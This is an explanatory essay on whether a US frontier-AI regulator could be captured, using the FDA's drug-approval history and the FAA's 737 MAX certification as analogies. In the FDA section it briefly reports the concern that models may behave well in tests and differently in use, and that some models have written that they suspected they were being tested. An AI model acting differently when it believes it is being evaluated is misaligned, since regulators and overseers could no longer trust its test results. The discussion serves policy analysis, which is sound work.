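# The FDA, the FAA and the NRC as Analogies in the Debate over Capture of an AI Regulator

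## What capture means and why three older agencies are cited

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently serves a special interest, usually the industry it regulates, to the public's detriment. It often comes up in the American debate over whether Congress should create an agency for frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few well-funded companies build. The United States has no such agency yet, so people argue from the records of older ones, repeatedly citing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

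All three agencies practise approval regulation, in which a firm must run tests and obtain the regulator's consent before it may sell or build a product. The FDA decides whether a new medicine may go on sale, based on evidence from the manufacturer's own trials that it is safe and that it works. It also rules on vaccines and many medical devices. The FAA approves an aircraft design with a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design with an airworthiness certificate. Under a practice called delegated certification, the manufacturer's employees make many of the safety findings on the agency's behalf. The NRC licenses the construction and operation of civilian nuclear reactors, as well as the handling of nuclear fuel, waste and many other radioactive materials. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI models, lists the three agencies'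 regimes as templates.

### What counts as capture

The best-known statement of the idea is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. Because the state has a power to coerce that firms lack, an industry with enough political power will ask it for subsidies, limits on new rivals, restraints on substitute products, or fixed prices. Industries usually prefer limits on rivals to subsidies, because new firms would take a share of the subsidies. Stigler's favourite example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines and had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938.

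Stigler also ran a small statistical test. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and the railways wanted trucks restricted. Stigler found looser limits in states with more trucks on farms, longer average rail hauls (where trucks competed less with trains) and better roads. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results are consistent with lobbying by farmers and railways, but Stigler acknowledged that the road variable could also reflect legislatures' concern for their roads.

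Evidence of this kind did not satisfy Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Stigler had advised readers to deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. But nearly every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word capture for regulation that repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges it should supply:

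- an account of the public interest, clear enough that an opponent could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Motive alone does not meet this test. Neither does a cosy relationship, or an official's move to a job at a regulated company, though either is a good reason to look further. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it, but even that case lacks enough proof of the industry's part. They concede that they may miss real cases. They are most likely to miss "cultural capture", in which officials who deal with an industry every day come to share its views, because their definition counts this only if the firms set out to bring it about. But a deferential regulator harms the public whether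 or not anyone planned the deference, so an agency can fail the public badly without meeting their definition of capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains from the regulation on balance, and strong when the public would do better with no regulation or with a wholly new agency. An allegation of weak capture is therefore an argument for repairing the agency. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish the kind Stigler had in mind, where rules keep rivals out, from "corrosive" capture, where firms get the rules or their enforcement loosened. The distinction matters for AI because people who say that Boeing captured the FAA are alleging corrosive capture, while those who say that OpenAI wants a licensing agency are mostly alleging that it wants rules that keep rivals out.

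In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, then asking whether special interests have pulled policy away from those statutes. No such statute exists yet for an AI agency, so any claim about its capture is a forecast, and the older agencies are the closest thing to data.

### Three predictions under one word

Opponents of an AI agency make at least three forecasts, often without distinguishing them. One is capture by industry, in either of the forms above. Another is capture by advocates, in which the agency would serve a cause or campaign group, here AI safety advocates, rather than the public. Carpenter and Moss allow for this in a footnote, noting that some activists may value safety more than the general public does. Stigler wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people" using the state.

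The remaining forecast, overcaution, can come true without anyone capturing the agency. Overcaution means refusing or delaying things whose benefits exceed their risks. An agency that approves products can wrongly approve a harmful one or wrongly delay a good one. Officials who fear the first error more than the second will be overcautious even if no one lobbies them.

Evidence for the forecast that a regulator will be overcautious can count against the forecast that it will be captured. An agency that delays a company's product for years does not seem to be serving that company, though it may be helping rivals whose products are already approved. The remedies also differ, since keeping more distance between the agency and industry might reduce capture but do nothing about overcaution, or make it worse.

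### Who cites the agencies, and for what

The comparison reached Congress on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, New York University professor emeritus Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. He later gave a fuller plan, which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has reproduced. Under this plan, a new agency would grant licences and could revoke them, models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities such as copying themselves, and independent experts would audit the results.

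Marcus wanted outside scientists to examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and thought this probably required a Cabinet-level body. He took the FDA as his model. As the law firm Pillsbury summarised the idea, developers would have to make a safety case and show that benefits outweigh harms, and the agency would review systems before and after release. Altman preferred nuclear precedents. He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency for global oversight, and he called the NRC "a great analogy", as Mangu-Ward (2024) reports in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*. Only Montgomery wanted rules on specific uses of AI instead of the technology itself, according to the Associated Press's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023).

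Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation, and some observers saw those pleas as the problem. Three weeks later Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson published *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group. They argued that a regulator for a single industry runs the highest risk of capture, because the agency and the industry share an interest in avoiding disruption. Incumbents who help write the first rules can raise their rivals' costs. Thierer and Chilson also predicted stagnation, because developers update AI systems weekly or even daily and a formal audit could be out of date before it was finished. They doubted that a single agency could have the right expertise, because AI in policing and AI in music pose different risks, and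 existing agencies, including the FDA, already know their own fields.

The expertise argument is strong against an agency for all of AI but much weaker against what Altman described, which would cover only the most capable models and test them for dangers that no existing agency specialises in. The worry about incumbents is harder to dismiss. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* names Anthropic and OpenAI as firms that could absorb the cost of approval far more easily than startups could. Altman has called the capture charge "transparently, intellectually dishonest", in a remark that Mangu-Ward quotes, but that is a complaint about the critics' motives and does not rebut the argument about cost. However, a fixed cost favours large firms even under a scrupulous regulator. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a drawback of licensing, and it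 is evidence of capture only if the large firms pushed for the cost in order to keep others out.

By 2026 "FDA for AI" had become shorthand for what the Trump administration opposed. Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times on 3 July that there would never be one under Trump. He predicted that such an agency would be too cautious and would slow releases by requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Yet weeks earlier the same government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused an OpenAI launch. It did so without an approval statute defining when officials could hold a model back or how a company could appeal. In a Lawfare interview about White House plans to vet models, the policy researcher Dean Ball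 discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make vetting mandatory.

That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the opposite. Their bill would ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until new safety rules exist, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would have to approve advanced systems before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). After Democrats won the incoming majority in Congress in the November midterms, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described the bill as gaining momentum, with moderate Democrats still uncommitted. Companies would need a permit to work on advanced AI at all, which is closer to the NRC's permission to build than to the FDA's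 permission to sell. They would also have to open their data centres and digital systems to the department. Its secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" and could change the definition later. That much discretion would make the department worth capturing for any group with a stake in its decisions.

### Advocates and professions as captors

In *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), carried by The Alpena News, the columnist Erick Erickson says he thinks Anthropic and the nonprofits its investors fund would capture an AI regulator. He starts from a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks and badges in their offices. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of such an evaluator. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's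 investors and staff". Erickson extends the point to the wider safety movement, writing that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both Anthropic investors, also fund AI safety groups, Moskovitz with more than $1 billion. If Congress creates an approval process based on model size, Erickson predicts, the agency's expert advisers will come from nonprofits that these donors fund, METR will do the evaluating, and Anthropic will meet a threshold that startups cannot.

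Part of this worry is reasonable. The summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, provides for an advisory board of AI experts, and many people with the relevant knowledge work at the companies or at nonprofits with safety-minded donors. But Erickson treats the advocates and Anthropic as one interest, and the bill is poor evidence for that. It would halt advanced development at Anthropic along with everyone else, and violators would face a "corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison. It is hard to see what an Anthropic shareholder gains from it. Industry and advocates also overlap in ways that fit his account less neatly, since Cappelletti reports that the bill's supporters include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

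Even with Anthropic set aside, the claim about advocates has to meet the usual tests for capture. Funding ties supply motive and access, but establishing capture would require showing that the advocates' efforts had made a regulator stricter than the public wants. It is far from obvious that the public wants less strictness. The AI Now Institute quotes a paper on frontier AI regulation that cites a January 2022 poll, taken before ChatGPT existed, in which 52 per cent supported a regulator that would pre-approve certain AI systems. The journalist Timothy Noah shares some of Erickson's suspicion but draws a different conclusion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), he calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

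In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) grants that regulated firms often shape their own rules, but observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors. He worries more that people whose work AI threatens would capture the regulator. Some of the strongest lobbies in American politics represent teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, and a central regulator would give them all a single agency to pressure. They could ask it, for instance, to require that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with a licensed profession. Ball, who has since worked on AI policy in the White House, thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts between consumers and special interests, and that a technical agency would let politicians avoid them. He proposes instead that private certifiers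 compete under government supervision, and that developers who choose to be certified get protection from some lawsuits.

This is probably the most original of the capture arguments, since it needs no collusion between the agency and the companies it regulates. But Ball's example of the licensed-human rule comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate, so professions can evidently press legislatures without waiting for a central regulator. A regulator whose statute covered only catastrophic risks would also have little power to grant what those professions want. Ball's argument therefore gets stronger as the regulator's mandate gets broader.

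### Five questions of fit

These forecasts follow from an older agency's record only if frontier AI resembles what that agency regulates, but a poor match can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several that treat the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for domestic regulation. Critics of the analogy usually object that AI is software, is led by private companies and changes fast. Hatz replies that such differences can be instructive. If a nuclear policy succeeded because of some feature that AI lacks, a designer of AI policy has learned what not to copy, and perhaps what to build in its place. The differences need to be specific, and five questions help to identify them.

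1. Can the agency identify the thing it regulates, and who makes it? Ball notes that only a few firms build frontier models, so the makers are easy to find. The product is harder to pin down, because developers alter their models almost weekly, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, count this among the places where the FDA comparison fits badly. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model.

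2. Can tests before release measure the risk? AEI doubts it: developers with full access to their own models still cannot predict when those models will state falsehoods, so a government certificate might offer false comfort. A test can be informative without being a guarantee, however, and the older agencies differ in how much their tests reveal.

3. Does the agency or the firm hold the expertise? Where the firm knows far more, Ball points out, officials find it hard not to defer. Industry influence can enter this way with no bribe and no promise of a job.

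4. Which error costs more, and who bears it? With a medicine, both errors fall largely on patients, some of whom take a harmful drug while others wait for a good one. A dangerous AI model could injure people who never used it, and a delayed one could hold back benefits across the whole economy.

5. Can anyone detect unapproved activity? An approval rule that developers can quietly evade burdens only those who obey it. Much of the literature that Hatz reviews finds software harder to monitor than nuclear material, and several of the works look to advanced chips instead, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

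## The FDA: does an approving agency delay more good than it prevents harm?

Most of the evidence on overcaution at the FDA concerns a 1962 law. Before then, a manufacturer had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not reject the application within sixty days. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, reached Americans this way. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute that followed, reports that about 20,000 American patients received the drug and that women among them gave birth to ten deformed babies.

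The 1962 amendments required a company to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people and to prove through controlled studies that the drug worked. A drug could also no longer go on sale just because the agency hadn't objected. The manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to market one product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### The drug lag

Critics soon argued that the law did more harm than good. In 1973 Sam Peltzman, a Chicago school economist, tried to estimate the law's cost in dollars. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a molecule nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The FDA objected that the decline had started before the law. Peltzman had allowed for this by modelling how introductions responded to growing demand for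 drugs, and found that the relationship changed once the law took effect.

Peltzman then asked how much money the proof-of-efficacy requirement had saved. If exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand just after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded there had been little waste to prevent. As Seidman summarises the results, consumers gained roughly $100 million a year from buying fewer useless drugs, but lost $300–400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and about $50 million more from weaker competition.

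The weak point in Peltzman's method is its assumption that doctors learn whether a drug works. Seidman explains that they might not, because a doctor without a controlled trial learns little from experience, relies heavily on the manufacturer for information, and does not pay for the drug. If doctors never discover that a drug is useless, it keeps selling and Peltzman's method counts it as valuable. An economist working for a federal review panel later thought there was not enough evidence to tell whether the amendments had helped or hurt consumers overall.

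Wardell (1973), a pharmacologist, made a comparison that doctors found easier to accept. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* lists the drugs that each country introduced between 1962 and 1971. By the end of the period, 98 were on sale in only one of the two countries, 77 of them in Britain. Another 82 had reached both. Britain got 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. Critics blamed slower approval for this drug lag, the later arrival of new medicines in one country than in others.

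Wardell also tried to show that the missing drugs mattered. Britain had approved a safer type of sleeping pill five years before the United States did. He estimated that accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills killed at least 3,700 Americans in those five years, and he thought that approving the safer type earlier and promoting it vigorously could have prevented about a third of such deaths. He extrapolated that share from prescribing habits in New Zealand, but even far fewer deaths would have been a scandal if a newly approved drug had caused them.

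The FDA told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that Americans were not missing any significant drug proven safe and effective. The following year, the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the claim and accepted that some foreign drugs offered gains. The United States still lagged behind Britain from 1977 to 1987, when Britain was first to introduce 114 new drugs and the United States 41, according to *The drug lag*, an updated comparison.

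But one of the drugs at issue proved harmful. At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name a single valuable drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman said he was no pharmacologist, but mentioned practolol, a heart drug. Two years later Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described 27 patients whose eyes the drug had damaged, three of whom suffered profound loss of sight. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call practolol the first British drug disaster since thalidomide.

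Practolol was not an isolated case. Between 1971 and 1992, more than twice as many new prescription drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons in Britain as in the United States. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, tested five explanations for the difference, including that Britain approved more drugs. They concluded that stricter and slower American review had kept unsafe drugs out. The count of withdrawals does not measure how many patients the other British drugs helped in the meantime, so it does not refute Wardell, but it makes his view that America had gained little from its caution hard to sustain.

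More recent critics add a third comparison, with off-label prescribing. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has not approved, and *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) treats this lightly regulated practice as evidence that medicine can manage without the agency's rulings. Those drugs have already passed a safety review, so the comparison is mainly about proof of efficacy. Much of Peltzman's work is also about efficacy, and his proposal to repeal the 1962 amendments would have kept the older safety review. An AI agency that tested only for dangerous capabilities, as Altman proposed, would resemble the FDA of 1938 more than the FDA of 1962, so the drug-lag evidence is weaker against it.

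### Visible and invisible victims

The critics' strongest argument may be their explanation of why an honest official would delay too much. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, their families can testify, and a committee can ask who signed the approval. A patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval usually doesn't know the drug exists. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, told Congress in 1974 that the agency could not find a single hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were so frequent that his staff had not tried to count them.

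The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* notes that the United States approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted everything drug companies said and thought there were enough drugs already.

The FDA's change of course in the early 1970s is a useful test for claims of capture. Its managers moved reviewers they considered too hostile to industry, and drug approvals followed. Associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader said the agency was giving in to the companies. A 700-page official investigation, released in 1977, found that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline the reviewers. It also found that industry did not dominate the agency, and that the new managers had decided for themselves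 that it should approve drugs more readily. The change favored industry, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because they require that industry's own actions bring about the change in policy.

Carpenter's broader account of the FDA's behaviour, *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that the agency's power rests on its reputation with doctors, patients, Congress and drug companies. An official can end a delay at any time but can never fully undo the approval of a harmful drug, so an agency that wants to protect its reputation will wait for more evidence. But it will hurry when a group whose opinion it values demands a drug. His earlier paper, *Protection without Capture* (2004), uses a mathematical model to show that such an agency can favour some firms over others without being captured. If he is right, a pattern of approvals that benefits established companies is weak evidence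 that they control the regulator.

The reputation account also suggests that the delay caused by approval can change, and the later record supports this. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. Downing and colleagues (2012), in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found a median review of 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 at Health Canada. Europe had meanwhile moved towards American standards, and Carpenter and Ezell say many observers now consider European regulation stricter than American.

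A quick review does not answer the critics' complaint, however. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, most of the cost of approval comes from the trials a company must run before it applies, and a comparison of review times leaves those out.

### The arithmetic of the two errors

Whether the FDA is too cautious depends on how often it makes each error and what each one costs. Leaving aside costs during the trial itself, the expected loss from a decision rule is:

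*(chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it anyway × cost of a wrong approval) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it × cost of a wrong rejection)*

Rejecting an effective drug is the extreme case of delay. For a trial of a given size, lowering the chance of approving a useless drug raises the chance of rejecting an effective one. The usual threshold is a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a useless drug, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the threshold that would minimise the expected loss for each of 25 leading causes of death. They scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1, using deaths and disability among the people who have it, and scored the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07 on the same scale.

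| Disease | Severity | Best threshold (usual: 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The paper's calculation for pancreatic cancer assumes that a candidate drug has an even chance of working and that the trial has 1,027 patients in each arm. With the usual threshold, the trial would reject about 19 per cent of drugs that work. The expected loss is then 0.5 × (0.025 × 0.07 + 0.19 × 0.71), or about 0.07 per patient. At the 27.9 per cent threshold, the trial would pass far more ineffective drugs but reject only about 1.2 per cent of working ones, and the loss would fall to about 0.014. For prostate cancer, the same calculation gives a stricter threshold than the usual one, though the difference is small.

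The FDA's standard looks much too cautious for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for some milder ones. This result depends heavily on the 0.07, which is an average. A drug with thalidomide's side effects would justify a far stricter threshold, but nobody knows beforehand which drug will have such effects. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), uses the same approach.

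The FDA has recently moved some way towards this kind of reasoning. Bayesian statistics combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. The agency published guidance on these methods for medical devices in 2010 but held off on drugs until now, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). Its new draft guidance covers using them as the main evidence that a drug is safe and effective. This changes how companies may argue that a drug works, but better statistics will not determine how much risk a dying patient should be allowed to take.

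### User fees and deadlines

Reviews got faster after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies user fees to fund its reviews in exchange for targets on speed. Fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs. Since 1997, the targets have been ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. Critics said at once that the arrangement would make the agency depend on the companies it judged, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees.

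*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) looked for harm from the deadlines. It studied approvals since 1950 and found that, after 1992, an unusual number came in the two months before a deadline. The Harvard Gazette reported that drugs approved in those two months were two to three times more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons than drugs approved in the months after a deadline. They included the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

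The FDA disputed this. Its figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among the last-minute approvals, but too few to be statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The researchers rechecked their data and stood by the result. A follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these drugs had higher rates of withdrawals and safety warnings. The finding is more persuasive because the drugs in the comparison group, which had missed a deadline, proved safer even though one might expect them to be the doubtful ones.

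This is good evidence that deadlines cause mistakes. It is weaker evidence of capture, since an understaffed agency with deadlines might rush in the same way even if taxpayers paid for everything. The fees still give companies leverage over the terms, and an AI agency would face more of it than the FDA does because its fees would come from a handful of companies. Congress could reduce that leverage by setting the fees in law and giving the companies no say over how the agency spends them.

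### Molecules and models

Drug approval works partly because drugs are easy to regulate. The molecule that the FDA approves is the molecule that patients take, so officials can pool data from thousands of people. They also know roughly which harms to look for. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely it is.

Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI lacks most of this. After a model's release, developers and customers can retrain it on new data or connect it to software that lets it do more, and either change can alter the risk. This makes it unclear when a modified model counts as a new product, or whether evidence about one version applies to another. The list of possible harms is also open-ended. Testers look for the dangers they can imagine, and Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that banking regulators ran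 before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They do not think the obstacles are permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop alongside statistics and pharmacology.

A drug also cannot detect that it is in a trial. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Some models have since written during a test that they suspected they were being tested. Such a model may still behave the same way in use, but a regulator could no longer assume that it would. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, whereas enrolling more patients in a drug trial does.

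Sale may also be the wrong point at which to require approval of an AI model. AI Now notes that the FDA's power over a drug comes from controlling its marketing. But an AI company can make great use of a model it never sells. It could keep its strongest model for its own staff, who might use it to write software or help build the next model. An agency that examined only products for sale would not review such a model, and if the agency were strict, companies would have a reason to keep more models in-house.

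The history of thalidomide is a partial answer. The drug reached Americans through unsupervised testing, and Congress responded by requiring permission before human trials. An AI law could likewise require permission before a company uses a model internally. The two cases would still differ, because thieves could copy and run an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug harms no one.

### Harm to people who never took the drug

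The drug-lag argument is strongest when a dying patient wants to take a risk and an official says no. It does not apply to a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the people at risk never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the model.

The calculation is also different for AI, because a single misuse could do enormous damage however many customers there are. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the harms from approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one both grow in proportion to the number of patients, so for common diseases the best approval threshold hardly depends on how many people are ill. To use invented figures for AI, if holding a model back for six months costs the economy $50 billion, and the disaster that officials fear would cost $10 trillion, the delay is worth it when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. For an ordinary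 failure costing $10 billion, no reduction in risk would justify the delay.

This favours an approval requirement limited to catastrophic risks over a general one, but the agency must still count the harm caused by delay. Delay can hurt third parties too, for instance if it holds up medical research or tools for defending computer networks. If a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public bears the harm of the delay and gains little safety. Drug trials supply the probabilities that go into the formula, but nobody has a comparable way to tell whether six months of review would cut the risk of an AI disaster by half a percentage point or not at all.

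Pressure on officials might not make them more cautious. Seidman observes that the bias towards visible victims can produce too little protection when nobody can identify the people harmed. If an approved model slightly raised the rate of fraud across a whole country, few victims could trace their loss to it, but a company waiting for approval could tell Congress exactly what each week of delay was costing it.

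### Approval as a source of knowledge

AI Now makes a different case for the FDA model, based on the evidence it makes companies produce rather than on how many bad products it stops. Citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, it argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to provide that evidence to sell them. AI companies have no such obligation, so the public knows little about their products. AI Now takes no position on whether to create an agency, and it thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications, such as a hiring tool, better than the general models underneath them. It would have companies prove benefits as well as safety. For a general-purpose model, this would bring back the part of the 1962 law that Peltzman attacked, but with "works" much less clearly defined.

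Congress could demand the information without giving anyone a veto, but the FDA's record suggests that companies would comply less well. Before approval, a company that skips a required trial cannot sell the drug. After approval, the agency often asks for further studies but has much less power to compel them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, where so much of the risk appears after release. Drug companies do have a strong reason to keep the FDA's goodwill, because they will soon need its approval for another product. Frontier developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, so a regulator that could delay the next model would have considerable influence over how a company looked after the last one.

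## The FAA: what happens when the maker certifies its own product?

Government staff at the FDA judge the evidence that companies supply, while the FAA lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the judging. People who expect industry to capture an AI regulator usually point to how this turned out for the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in the two years after its approval.

### How a design gets its type certificate

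The approval of a new airliner runs roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA sets the certification basis, which is the list of regulations that the design must meet. The agency adds special conditions for features that the regulations did not foresee.
2. The manufacturer writes certification plans explaining how it will prove each point, for example by flight test or calculation. The FAA decides which findings its own engineers will make and which it will delegate.
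3. The manufacturer runs the tests and writes safety assessments. These grade each possible failure by its consequences, and worse failures have to be rarer. A catastrophic one should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.
4. For each requirement, an FAA engineer or a delegate finds that the design complies.
5. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, a separate group of FAA specialists decides what training airline pilots need, and the agency issues the type certificate.

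The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing as its delegates, and they reported to the agency. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the company selects and manages the delegates itself. They can approve test plans, witness tests and accept Boeing's data as proof of compliance. They can also inspect finished aircraft and issue airworthiness certificates, but only the FAA can issue a type certificate. When the MAX crashed, the ODA had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of little more than 40 people oversaw them. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing without delegates would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

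Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as an amendment to the 737's 1967 certificate rather than as a new design. In such cases the manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, sometimes under older regulations. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine the approval. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's report, found that the rule for changed designs had worked for separate changes but had not dealt adequately with their combined effect.

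### MCAS and the two crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with older models. MCAS read the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the nose rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

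The first version of MCAS worked only in tight turns at high speed. It also needed a signal from a g-force sensor before it acted, and it could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force requirement and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Every MAX had two angle sensors, but MCAS relied on one, which the House Transportation Committee (2020) called a breach of an FAA requirement. If the pilots corrected the tail, MCAS could reset and push the nose down again. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues.

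Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds. It therefore did not class the failure as catastrophic, and considered a single sensor acceptable. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots what to do if the tail's stabilizer moves by itself, without naming MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302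 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

### Capture, deception or too few engineers

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, calls the FAA's poor oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". The staff, who collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, once over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the ODA members who answered reported undue pressure. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that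 the international panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on ODA members.

Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. The overruling of the engineers is fairly good evidence that it did. So is the lobbying by Boeing and its trade association for a 2018 law that pushed the FAA to delegate more. But that law came more than a year after the FAA approved the MAX, and neither of the engineers' disputes concerned MCAS. The committee showed convincingly that the FAA often gave way to Boeing, though it is less clear that MCAS was approved for that reason.

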